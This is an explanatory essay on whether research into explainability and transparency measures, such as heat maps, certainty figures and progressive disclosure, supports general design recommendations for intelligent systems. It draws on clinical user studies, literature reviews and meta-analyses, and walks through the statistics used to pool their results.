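# Can research on explainability and transparency yield general design recommendations for intelligent systems?

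## What are transparency measures, and what would count as a general design recommendation?

A transparency measure is any design feature that discloses how a piece of software works, what it is doing or how certain its outputs are. Examples include the heat map that a diagnostic program lays over a scan, the percentage beside a rain forecast, and the panel that shows an autopilot's next manoeuvre. Designers add such features hoping that people will understand the software better and use it more wisely. Researchers have tested many of them on people, with conflicting results, and it is unclear how far a result from one system can guide the design of another.

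A study of brain tumours illustrates the difficulty. Doctors sort the tumours called gliomas into grades, and treatment depends partly on whether a tumour is a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a grade II or III glioma. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to grade 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctor gave an unaided opinion, could revise it after seeing the grade an AI model predicted, and could revise it again after seeing a heat map of the regions that had most influenced the prediction. The doctors were right on 82.5% of scans unaided, 87.7% after seeing the prediction, and 88.5% after seeing the heat map. The last increase amounts to one extra correct scan for every five doctors, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.35, meaning that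 if the heat map had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about a third of the time).

It is not clear from this study that designers of other systems should leave out heat maps. The model alone was right on 88.0% of these scans, so a doctor who copied it would have done as well as the group did with both aids. The doctors had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the heat map. The researchers recruited through their own clinical network, where 35 of the 236 people they contacted took part. They attribute the result to the maps marking a place on the scan without naming any clinical feature or reason, which left doctors with no good way to catch a wrong prediction. If so, the result may not extend to other kinds of explanation. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* is a closer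 match for breast-imaging software, because it tested radiologists judging suspicious breast lesions. A heat map alone did not improve their accuracy either, but a heat map together with a figure for the model's certainty raised it by 2.8%.

### Terms that differ between fields

An intelligent system, in the broad sense that covers all this research, is software that predicts, recommends, decides or acts by inference from data or rules. Examples include film recommenders, plant automation and language models. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) uses a narrower definition from the computer scientist Singh, under which a system is intelligent if people need to attribute things like intentions and beliefs to it in order to understand or predict its behaviour. This definition captures why such systems confuse people, but whether a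 system meets it can depend on the observer, since a customer may need to attribute beliefs to a system that an engineer can understand without them.

An explanation is a transparency measure that gives reasons, either for a particular output or for the system's general behaviour. A certainty figure on its own gives no reasons, so it is a transparency measure but not an explanation. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) similarly distinguishes transparency, which is insight into a model, from explainability, which is the translation of that insight into something a person can understand. The same insight can therefore be explained differently to different audiences.

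In machine learning, transparency is usually a property of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) reports that "transparent" is also used informally to mean the opposite of a black box. A short decision rule is transparent in this sense even if no user sees it.

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, transparency refers to what the operator can understand. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines it as "the understandability and predictability of the system" and divides it into display transparency, which covers what the system is doing now, and explainability, which covers the reasons for what it did. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) contrasts this "seeing-into"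 sense with a "seeing-through" sense, in which the technology is so well designed that it seems invisible. So a human-factors researcher would call a neural network at least partly transparent if its screen showed its next action, even though a machine-learning researcher would call the same network opaque.

Researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies the design of interfaces, use the most terms for transparency and related ideas. Eiband and colleagues reviewed 222 papers and compared eight terms that are often used interchangeably, including scrutability and intelligibility. The differences they found were in what researchers assume about users. Researchers working on explainability tend to consider users who want to use the system better, while those working on transparency also consider users who question how the system came about and what it is for. Four years later, *Human-Centered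 Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still found definitions that refer to a generic "user" without accounting for differences in users' needs and abilities.

Two papers can both report that transparency raised trust even though one tested a simpler model and the other a status panel. Anyone combining results therefore has to sort them by the feature that people saw.

For explanations, one useful sorting is by form. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, uses three explanation types, and a refused loan application can illustrate each:

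- A *feature attribution* identifies the inputs that mattered, for instance a bar chart in which low income is the longest bar. The neurosurgeons' heat map belongs here too, with regions of the scan as the inputs.
- A *counterfactual* gives a change that would alter the output: with £3,000 more income, the system would have approved the loan.
- An *example-based* explanation presents similar cases, such as five past applicants with nearly the same record and what became of their loans.

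### Outcomes, and why they come apart

Whether a measure "works" depends on what the researchers counted. Six outcomes account for most of the literature.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person's grasp of how the system reaches its outputs | Comprehension questions, ratings of clarity |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system | Rating scales |
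| Appropriate reliance | Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | Choices on cases where the system is right and cases where it errs |
| Task performance | How well the person does the job with the system's help | Accuracy, speed |
| Workload | The mental effort that the job takes | Ratings of effort, eye movements |
| Situation awareness | An operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next | Questions during a simulation |

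Explanations can change some of these outcomes without changing others. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features dermatologists look for and marks them on the image of a skin lesion. They compared this with showing clinicians the system's diagnosis without an explanation. Among 116 clinicians, explanations raised trust in the system by about 18% and confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Their accuracy went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

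An explanation can increase users' agreement with a system without improving their accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, either the user or the system is right whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 cases out of 100, and each is right on ten of those. If an explanation persuades the user to give way every time, agreement rises from 80 cases to 100, but accuracy stays the same because the user corrects ten errors and makes ten new ones. To improve accuracy, an explanation has to be more persuasive when the system is right than when it is wrong. In the dermatology study, clinicians' agreement with the system rose from 77.1% to 79.5% overall. On the cases the system got wrong, it rose from 63% to 67.9%. That second rise would be an increase in overreliance (following advice when it is wrong), but it could be due to chance (P = 0.126).

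People may ask for transparency measures that do not improve their accuracy. Radiologists interviewed about chest X-ray software for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* treated heat maps as essential, and one said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The radiologists in the breast-lesion study were no more accurate with a heat map alone. The tasks differ, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but a designer who relied on interviews would have missed the second.

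People who supervise machinery may also face a trade-off between situation awareness and workload, since a fuller display can tell them more but also gives them more to read. The evidence is mixed on how often workload increases. The National Academies cite one study in which information about uncertainty increased workload and several in which greater transparency did not.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust improved in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decision-making improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two found a benefit. The decision-making count is probably too generous. It includes the neurosurgeons as a success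 because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came from the prediction, and the heat map added less than a point. To isolate what an explanation contributes, a study has to compare it with AI support without explanations.

### The form of a design recommendation

A design recommendation that evidence could confirm or refute has roughly this form:

> For users U doing task T, feature D improves outcome O by at least δ, compared with alternative C.

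Medical reviewers, such as Ud Din and colleagues, use much the same frame when they specify participants, intervention, comparator and outcome. In the glioma study, U is neurosurgeons and trainees, T is grading a tumour from MRI with a model that is right 88% of the time, D is one kind of heat map, O is accuracy and C is the prediction alone. The designer has to choose δ, the smallest gain that would justify the feature. A heat map takes time to build and read, so a gain of 0.8 points might not be worth having, even though it would be statistically significant in a study of thousands of doctors. A non-significant result in a study of 35 does not establish that the gain is zero.

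Recommendations differ in how much of this form they fill in. A *universal* recommendation leaves U and T open. For example, Laato, Mäntymäki and colleagues reviewed the literature on explaining AI to end users and recommended offering personalised explanations on demand, without specifying a task or profession. To support such advice, researchers would need experiments across a wide range of users and tasks, with a useful gain in nearly all of them. A good average would not be enough, because the designer's system might be one of the exceptions.

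*Conditional* recommendations name the users, the task and the circumstances. An example would be to show radiologists the model's certainty along with the heat map when they judge suspicious breast lesions. There has to be evidence of a benefit under those conditions, preferably from several systems and research teams, because otherwise the recommendation only restates the result of one experiment. If the recommendation also implies that a condition matters, there should be evidence that the benefit shrinks or disappears without it.

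A *process* recommendation describes how to find the right design without specifying what that design will be. Jin and colleagues come close to this when they argue for clinical studies of AI assistance on each specific task. Such advice is easier to defend across domains because it does not predict what will work, but for the same reason it gives designers less to start from. It also needs its own kind of evidence, namely that teams who follow the procedure produce better systems than teams who do not.

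### Reading a meta-analysis

To judge how far a recommendation extends, researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented.

Suppose people who see explanations get 78% of cases right on average, people with AI-only support get 75%, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here 3/10 = 0.3. This allows a study that scored percentages to be compared with one that used a ten-point scale. Many authors, including Haag, report Hedges' g, which is the SMD with a correction for small samples. An SMD of 0.3 is modest. A random member of the better group would score higher than a random member of the other about 58% of the time.

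A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With 50 people in each group, the interval around 0.3 runs from about −0.09 to 0.69, so the explanation might have no effect or a sizeable one. With 500 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.18 and 0.42.

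Now suppose twenty experiments each have a standard error (the typical size of an experiment's chance error) of 0.1. Their SMDs are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with four experiments at each value. A *random-effects* meta-analysis estimates both the average and the spread of the true effects, which it assumes vary between experiments because tasks and users differ. Haag chose this model for that reason. The estimated average is 0.2, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.34, so explanations help on average.

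The *heterogeneity*, or variation in true effects, qualifies that answer. If the experiments differed only by chance, the squared distances of their results from the average, each divided by the squared standard error, should add up to about 19, but they add up to 160. *I²* is the share of observed variation that chance does not explain, which here is (160 − 19)/160, or 88%. Because it is a proportion, it does not measure how far apart the true effects are. If each experiment had been much smaller, with a standard error of 0.3, the same spread of true effects would have given an I² of around 45%, even though the risk to a designer would have been the same.

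A *prediction interval* measures that risk directly. It is the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting is expected to fall, so it combines uncertainty about the average with the spread of true effects, which here has a standard deviation of about 0.27. The interval is 0.2 ± 0.59, or −0.39 to 0.79. The explanation would make people worse at the task in roughly one new setting out of four, even though the confidence interval for the average is entirely above zero. More experiments of the same sort would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval.

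A designer would like to know beforehand which settings are bad. A *moderator* is a feature of the task, user, system or study that the size of the effect varies with. Suppose the eight experiments with the largest effects all gave people plenty of time, and the other twelve put them under time pressure. The average effects are then 0.5 and 0, which suggests a conditional recommendation to use the measure when people have plenty of time. That recommendation would still be tentative, because the unhurried experiments may also have used easier tasks or different users, and trying enough ways of splitting twenty studies will produce an impressive difference by chance. An experiment that randomly assigns people to more or less time gives much better evidence.

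Explanations can also improve average accuracy while some users in the same setting do worse. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a revised version of the skin-lesion system on 76 dermatologists. This time, explanations raised average accuracy from 79.9% with AI-only support to 82.7% (P = 0.013). The participants saw the same images in both phases, with explanations added in the second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, stayed the same for 22 and fell for 20. Each dermatologist judged only 16 images, so a single changed answer moves a score by roughly six percentage points, and many of the 20 declines may be due to chance.

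## What have designers been advised so far, and how much of it has been tested?

Apart from standards such as IEEE 7001 and legal duties to explain decisions, most advice on transparency comes from two kinds of research. Some researchers design a feature for one product and write up what they learned. Others collect recommendations from many such papers. Either method can produce sensible suggestions, but neither shows on its own that following the suggestions leads to better products.

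### Where the advice comes from

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes six months of work on the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, a fitness app that computes a new training plan for each user every week. Users could not see how the app chose their workouts, and this caused problems. Some thought human coaches wrote the plans, and contacted customer service to ask the coaches to change them. When the app scheduled shorter workouts to let people recover, some users did two or three days' worth in one session, which risks injury.

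The team looked for guidelines to follow and found that earlier researchers disagreed. Kulesza and colleagues had found that people understood a system better when its explanations were more complete, and that completeness did not spoil the experience of using it. Lim and Dey had argued that answering every question a user might have would be "excessive and may even be detrimental". Pu and Chen had found that the right amount depended on the product, since people were satisfied with a short explanation for a recommended book but wanted more for a car or a house. The Freeletics team therefore decided not to write more guidelines. They offered a process recommendation instead, with five stages:

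1. *Find out how the system works.* The app's developers explained the algorithm, and the team reduced it to its key components. Two mattered most: a twelve-week training cycle with built-in recovery, and nine performance classes, to which the app assigns people by their workout times.
2. *Find out what users believe.* The team interviewed 14 active users and asked them to draw how they thought the app worked. None knew that it used six months of workout times to set their class, and they were unaware of the training cycle.
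3. *Choose what to explain.* Eleven people sorted 19 cards, each describing one component briefly or in detail, by how much it interested them. Four of the detailed cards came out on top.
4. *Build prototypes.* Researchers and company staff sketched ideas, voted on them and turned two into clickable versions of the app.
5. *Test them.* Sixteen users each tried one prototype and answered questions about how the app works.

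Fifteen of the 16 gave correct or mostly correct answers about the training cycle, and 14 did so about the performance classes. These results differ greatly from the earlier interviews, but the team questioned different people, just after they had explored the explanations. No comparison group answered the same questions after using the existing app. The team did not measure trust, or whether people stopped cramming several workouts into one session. So the study shows that users can learn these facts from these screens, but not whether they would train more safely.

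Eiband and colleagues' review of 222 papers is more abstract. The reviewers sorted research by the questions it assumes users have, such as "Why did the system do X?" or "How can I correct system errors?" They then compared what users are assumed to want to know, how they are supposed to find out, and what kind of knowledge they should gain. A designer can use this framework to check their own assumptions and notice, for instance, that a screen explaining why the app chose a workout doesn't help someone who wants to tell the app that it chose badly. However, the reviewers took the questions from the papers themselves, and they point out that researchers do not always get such questions from actual users. The framework therefore cannot show which questions the users of a particular product have.

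In *How to explain AI systems to end users* (2022), Laato, Tiainen and colleagues give a more conventional list of recommendations. They narrowed 808 papers to 25 empirical studies and extracted 16 recommendations, including some that the original researchers had only implied. The support for each one is thin. Seven studies back the most widely shared recommendation, that no single solution fits every case. Six back personalising explanations and five back providing them on demand, while six of the 16 recommendations rest on a single study each. These figures count how many studies gave each piece of advice, not how many tested it. Laato and colleagues warn against blindly trusting findings from such a young field and urge practitioners to measure the effects on their own users.

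Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers on the screens through which people view and explore explanations in *Explanation User Interfaces*. Eighty of the papers present an interface with design guidelines, and ten present only a framework. The reviewers drew out six principles: design around the user, let people interact with explanations, be open about the system's reliability to build trust, offer views at several levels of detail, add contextual information, and personalise. They also built a website called HERMES, where designers can filter guidelines by application, type of user, type of model and other features.

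Of the papers behind these principles, 33 measured trust and 30 measured understandability, but only 14 measured task performance. The first dermatology study showed that an explanation can raise trust without clearly improving accuracy. A principle drawn from studies of trust may therefore be poor advice for a designer who needs users to make fewer mistakes.

### Where the advice agrees, conflicts or says too little

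The table sets the fitness-app process beside the two reviews. It omits the framework of user questions, which does not prescribe designs.

| Design question | Eiband and colleagues (fitness app) | Laato and colleagues | Cappuccio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to explain | Show a short explanation, with more on request | Explain on demand, but make sure people find the explanations | Disclose information in increments and let people explore it |
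| How to fit the user | Ask the product's own users what they want to know | Personalise, and link explanations to what users already believe | Adapt to expertise, culture and existing beliefs |
| How much to reveal | The components that users find relevant | Consider which part to explain; give access to source data when stakes are high | Offer both summaries and details |
| Uncertainty | No specific advice | Communicate it | Show confidence scores and error rates |
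| Past cases | No specific advice | Prefer general explanations to particular past cases | Similar cases can help to clarify the model's behaviour |

All three support giving detail on request and fitting explanations to the user. Their agreement on the first point is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers borrow advice from one another. The Freeletics team made detailed explanations available on request because Kulesza and colleagues had recommended it. According to the team, those researchers had assumed that it would work best. When the team tried it, several participants completely overlooked the buttons and links to the details.

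That result shows a tension in the list by Laato and colleagues, which recommends both making explanations easy to find and not showing them all the time. A designer can follow both recommendations with a button that people notice but that does not distract them. Deciding how prominent to make the button is difficult, and neither recommendation helps with that.

The advice about past cases conflicts more directly. The recommendation to avoid them rests on one study, although participants in two others also judged explanations least fair when they compared their case with earlier ones. Cappuccio and colleagues, by contrast, list similar cases among the displays that can make a model's behaviour clearer. Both could be right, since an applicant may learn how a lending system behaves from five similar applications and still resent being compared with them. The designer first has to decide whether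 understanding or perceived fairness matters more, and neither review resolves that question.

Some items are too vague for any experiment to refute. In five of their 16 recommendations, Laato and colleagues only ask the designer to bear something in mind: the context, possible misconceptions, the existence of trade-offs, whether to use visuals, and which part of the system to explain. No result could count against "acknowledge the existence of trade-offs", because it specifies neither a feature nor an outcome. HERMES can be just as general. In the reviewers' worked example, an imaginary company building software to help clinicians diagnose cancer is advised by the site to place explanations alongside contextual information and adjust their depth to the user. The company would still have to work out which information to show and how detailed the explanations should be. The reviewers say many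 of the guidelines remain broad or generic.

"Personalise explanations" has a similar problem, though it seems more definite. If a personalised explanation did no better than a standard one, a defender could always reply that the designers had personalised it in the wrong way. To be testable, the recommendation would have to specify which user characteristic matters and which version each group should get. For example, designers could give nurses a one-sentence reason and data scientists a chart of the inputs, and predict that each group will make fewer errors with its own version than with the other group's.

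### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure is a more specific form of the advice to give detail on request. The system starts with very little information and reveals more each time the user asks. Interface designers have long used it to hide advanced controls from beginners, as in the Xerox Star computer and early word processors. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed using it for explanations, after two studies of the E-meter, a program they had built.

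The E-meter rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It combines the learned positive or negative weights of up to 600 words that appear in the text into an overall score. On average its scores were off by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the user typed, to show how it affected the score.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions. The remaining 74 watched a demonstration of both versions and predicted how accurate each would be. They then used each version to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Half started with the gauge-only version.

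Before using the program, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, by about a third of a point on the rating scale (p = 0.022). Afterwards, their preferences split evenly, 37 to 37. Trust and workload did not differ significantly between the two versions. The lack of a workload difference is a little surprising, because 13 people gave distraction as a reason for preferring the plain gauge. Either the colours annoyed people without making the task harder, or the questionnaire was too crude to detect the extra effort.

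About a quarter of the people who preferred the plain gauge liked it because they thought it took the context of their writing into account, when both versions used the same word-by-word calculation. The coloured words also showed errors that the gauge did not. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw that the program had marked it as unimportant, and "couldn't get past that".

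In the second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students and could analyse ten of the interviews. Six students saw the coloured words while typing, and the other six saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students thought the program coloured too many words, and some were puzzled that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. One student pointed at the button again and asked whether clicking it would do anything. The interviewer said it would not show any more and asked what the student had hoped to see. The student replied, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does."

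That exchange gave Springer and Whittaker the idea for a design with several steps. The user would first see only the gauge. One press of the button would show a sentence about the method, and another would show the few words that mattered most. Further presses would show the remaining words and then details of the data or the model. They did not build or test this design. The button in their second study had only one step, and they did not report the survey answers that could have been used to compare the two groups of six.

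The recommendation therefore goes well beyond what the experiments showed. The first study gives decent evidence that people's expectations of a transparency measure can differ from their opinion after using it, and that constant detail does not suit everyone. An even split between two versions is compatible with progressive disclosure, but equally with a simple on/off switch, which one participant asked for. Testing progressive disclosure would require comparing people who get explanations in steps with those who get all the detail at once and those who get only the gauge. Researchers would also need to measure an outcome such as understanding or appropriate reliance, which neither study compared between versions.

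The choice of outcome matters because Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first, partly because it hides errors that would put them off. Hiding errors may be harmless in a program that rates diary entries. But the researchers also sketch a version for predicting patients' risk of disease, which would first show the risk score and a short explanation. If that first screen hid signs that the prediction was wrong, and a busy doctor never asked for more, progressive disclosure could increase overreliance. The researchers acknowledge that errors had minor consequences in their own studies and that higher-stakes settings need separate research.

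### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many explainable AI papers include any human testing. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Papers | Share of total |
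|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract contains terms for explainable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract also contains terms suggesting human evaluation | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Contains some form of human study | 128 | 0.70% |

The share of these papers that tested explanations on people is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The researchers read only the 253 papers that passed the second stage, and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having no human study. To pass, a paper needed a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in its title or abstract. The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. A paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 200 nurses" would have failed unless its title or abstract also contained a listed phrase.

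Other reviews suggest a higher figure. Cappuccio and colleagues included only papers with a user study and found 146 on explanation interfaces alone, more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in their much broader search. Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Conference papers may not be typical of the whole literature, so 20% is not a reliable estimate for the 18,254 either. But it is nearly three times the 7% that Suh and colleagues argue would be the true share even if their search had missed nine studies out of ten.

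Not every paper on explainable AI needs a human study. Many propose algorithms, and researchers can show on a computer that a new method calculates feature attributions faster. Other papers are for developers who want to debug a model, or for scientists who use explanations to look for patterns in data. Suh and colleagues accept that the scientific papers may not need user tests, and suppose that they are a small minority, but did not count them. A human study becomes necessary when a paper claims that people will understand or use a system better. This also applies to tools for developers, which would need to be tested with developers.

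The researchers read the 237 on-topic papers with terms suggesting human evaluation and found that 109 contained no human study. Some of these only used data from people to train a model, or compared the model's output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Many of the other 128 asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously flawed alternative. So a designer who sees "human feedback" or "user evaluation" in an abstract cannot assume that anyone measured whether the explanation helped people.

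### Whether anyone has tested the guidelines

An experiment on one explanation tests that explanation and not the general advice behind it, so even a perfect count of user studies would not show whether design guidelines work. To test the guidelines directly, researchers would give them to some design teams and not to others, set all the teams the same task, and measure how well people do with the resulting products.

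None of the five sets of advice described above comes with a test of this kind. Laato and colleagues leave practitioners to measure the effects of their recommendations. Cappuccio and colleagues have not yet evaluated HERMES with users, and plan to study its effect on design practice later. The framework of user questions is meant to clarify researchers' assumptions, so it contains no predictions about products. Nobody had built the full version of progressive disclosure when its inventors recommended it.

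The Freeletics project comes closest to a test, because the team used their own process to build a prototype and tried the prototype on users. But they were still devising the process as they followed it, and no second team redesigned the same app without it. The good scores in the final test could be due to the process, or to eight people, including two professional interface designers and a sports scientist, spending six months on the problem. The researchers believe the process would work for other complex products, but say this needs further evaluation in comparable real-world settings.

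## Do explanations improve people's decisions on average?

Many researchers have tested whether explanations improve users' decisions, although nobody has compared design teams with and without guidelines. In a typical experiment on explanations, people make a few dozen decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Some people see only an AI model's prediction, others also see an explanation, and the researchers count how many decisions each group gets right.

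Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to pool these experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found 393 articles, but only nine reported suitable experiments in enough detail. People who saw a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help (standardized mean difference 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79), but hardly any better than people who saw only the prediction (0.07, −0.15 to 0.30).

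The average gain of 0.07 came from only 11 comparisons, some with very few participants. The largest gain, 1.36, came from an experiment on choosing insulin doses in which only 15 people saw the explanation. With so little data, the true average effect could be anywhere from mildly harmful to quite useful.

### Why the comparison group matters

One of the nine articles, by Buçinca and colleagues, shows why the two results differ so much. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether the fat content was above a threshold. They were right 46.5% of the time unaided, 68% with the AI's prediction, and 74% with the prediction and an explanation. The prediction accounts for 21.5 percentage points of the total 27.5-point gain, and the explanation for at most six. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the whole gain to "explainable AI".

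A designer whose software already makes predictions needs to know about the six points. Schemmer and colleagues found 33 comparisons between people given AI support with explanations and people given no support, but only 11 with people given AI support without explanations. Most of the evidence that seemed to favour explanations therefore could not separate their effect from that of the AI support itself.

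Researchers also disagree about what AI-only support includes. Schemmer and colleagues counted the model's confidence score as a kind of explanation. Haag, whose meta-analysis is the largest on this question, still counted a group as AI-only if it saw one. If confidence scores help people, Haag's comparison will understate how much an explanation adds to a bare prediction. The understatement may be small, because adding the score moved accuracy from 79.9% to 80.1% in an experiment on dog breeds by Fügener and colleagues.

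### The average across 27 articles

Haag included 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues. An interim version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), included 14. Haag only accepted experiments that put different people in each group, because people who work under several conditions can carry what they learn from one to the next. This excluded designs like the glioma study, in which each doctor saw the prediction and then the heat map. Haag also left out experiments that asked people to guess what the model would predict, since someone can be good at that without doing the actual task any better.

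| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained AI against no support | Explained AI against AI-only support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimates barely changed as the evidence grew. This is reassuring, although the three analyses are not independent because they share some experiments. The estimated effect of explanations was the same in 2026 as in 2024, and it became statistically significant only because more data narrowed the interval.

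An SMD of 0.09 is very small. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues used to compare explained AI with AI-only support, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was mostly between 5 and 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or one extra correct decision in about 110. Explained AI would improve accuracy by about five points over no support, and nearly all of that gain would come from the AI's prediction.

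An experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Haag's 68 comparisons with AI-only support had 7,706 participants in total. Almost any single experiment is therefore too small to show whether an explanation has an effect of this size.

The effects also vary. In the comparison with unaided people, I² was 86%, and it was still 84% after Haag removed the three most unusual results. Some of that variation must come from the predictions, since good predictions help people more than poor ones. In the comparison with AI support without explanations, where both groups see the same predictions, I² was 50%.

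### Weaker studies and different explanation types

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research. The most common problem was that researchers did not explain how they had assigned people to groups. Some had also excluded participants after assigning them, which can make the groups differ in ways unrelated to the explanation. Haag then compared the effects of explanations across risk ratings and across the three explanation types. The table shows the results beside those from the 2024 version.

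| Subgroup | Effect over AI-only support, 14 articles | Effect over AI-only support, 27 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.07 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | −0.02 | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High risk of bias | 0.38 | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |
| Feature attribution | 0.06 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

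In the 2026 analysis, effects rose steadily with the risk of bias, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Excluding the high-risk studies lowers the pooled effect from 0.09 to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer statistically significant. For a designer the change is trivial, because the average gain only falls from about one percentage point to slightly less.

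Weak methods may not explain the pattern. Only four studies had a high risk of bias. If weak methods generally exaggerated the benefits of AI support, they should also have done so in the comparison with unaided people, but there the low-risk studies had a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37). That difference could easily be due to chance, however, and the high-risk studies stood out in both versions of the main comparison, so the average is probably a little exaggerated.

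These results give designers little reason to choose one explanation type over another. Feature attribution is the only type whose interval excludes zero, but the intervals overlap a great deal, and the test for differences between the types found nothing notable (p = 0.49). In the 2024 figures, counterfactual and example-based explanations had the largest estimates and feature attribution had the smallest, but the apparent advantage of counterfactuals had disappeared two years later.

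Haag concludes that current evidence does not support recommending one explanation type for every system, and suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more. That advice seems right, but the analysis does not show that the types are equally good. The interval for counterfactuals includes both a gain of two percentage points and a similar loss. The counterfactual category also includes rules that list which changes would not alter the output, and people might use those quite differently from explanations of which changes would.

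### What a designer could expect in a new setting

A designer needs a prediction interval to judge how likely an explanation is to make decisions worse. Schemmer and colleagues report a very wide one, from −0.59 to 0.74, for AI support with explanations compared with AI support alone.

Haag's published figures are enough for a rough calculation, if one assumes that all 68 comparisons were equally large:

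1. The confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, so the standard error is about 0.038.
2. With equally large comparisons, the variance of the results is 68 times the square of the standard error, or about 0.096.
3. I² is 50%, so half of that variance, 0.048, reflects differences in the true effects. Their standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.22.
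4. Adding the small uncertainty about the average gives a prediction interval of 0.09 ± 0.44, or about −0.35 to 0.53.

By this estimate, explanations would reduce accuracy in about one new setting out of three. The interval is approximate because it treats the comparisons as equal in size, which they were not. But the same method gives −0.63 to 0.77 for the older meta-analysis, which is close to the published interval.

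Haag identified five estimates that were unusually far from what the statistical model predicted. Without them, the average is 0.10, but I² falls to 15%. The same rough calculation then gives a prediction interval from about −0.1 to 0.3, and explanations would do harm in only about one setting in seven.

These two intervals correspond to different views of the evidence. On one view, the effect of explanations depends heavily on context, and the average of 0.09 combines settings where they help a lot with others where they do harm. Researchers should then look for the conditions that separate the two. On the other view, explanations have a small and fairly uniform effect in all but a few odd cases, so such conditions would explain little. Haag's discussion draws on both views, attributing most of the variation to a few results but also describing the effect as highly dependent on context.

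Small experiments would produce some of the disagreement between studies even if explanations had the same effect in every setting. In the rough calculation, a typical comparison has a chance error of about 0.22, so if the true effect were exactly 0.10 everywhere, about a third of the experiments would still find that explanations made people's decisions worse. Conflicting results therefore do not settle whether context matters, though they are often the reason for thinking it does.

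On the other hand, removing the most extreme results will make any set of studies look more uniform. Even if the true effects followed a bell curve, about three of the 68 results would be extreme enough to be flagged, and removing them would reduce I² from 50% to around 35%. It actually fell to 15%, which slightly favours the view that most effects are similar. But the five unusual results could come from settings where explanations have large effects. If a designer's product resembled one of those settings, the narrower interval would be misleading.

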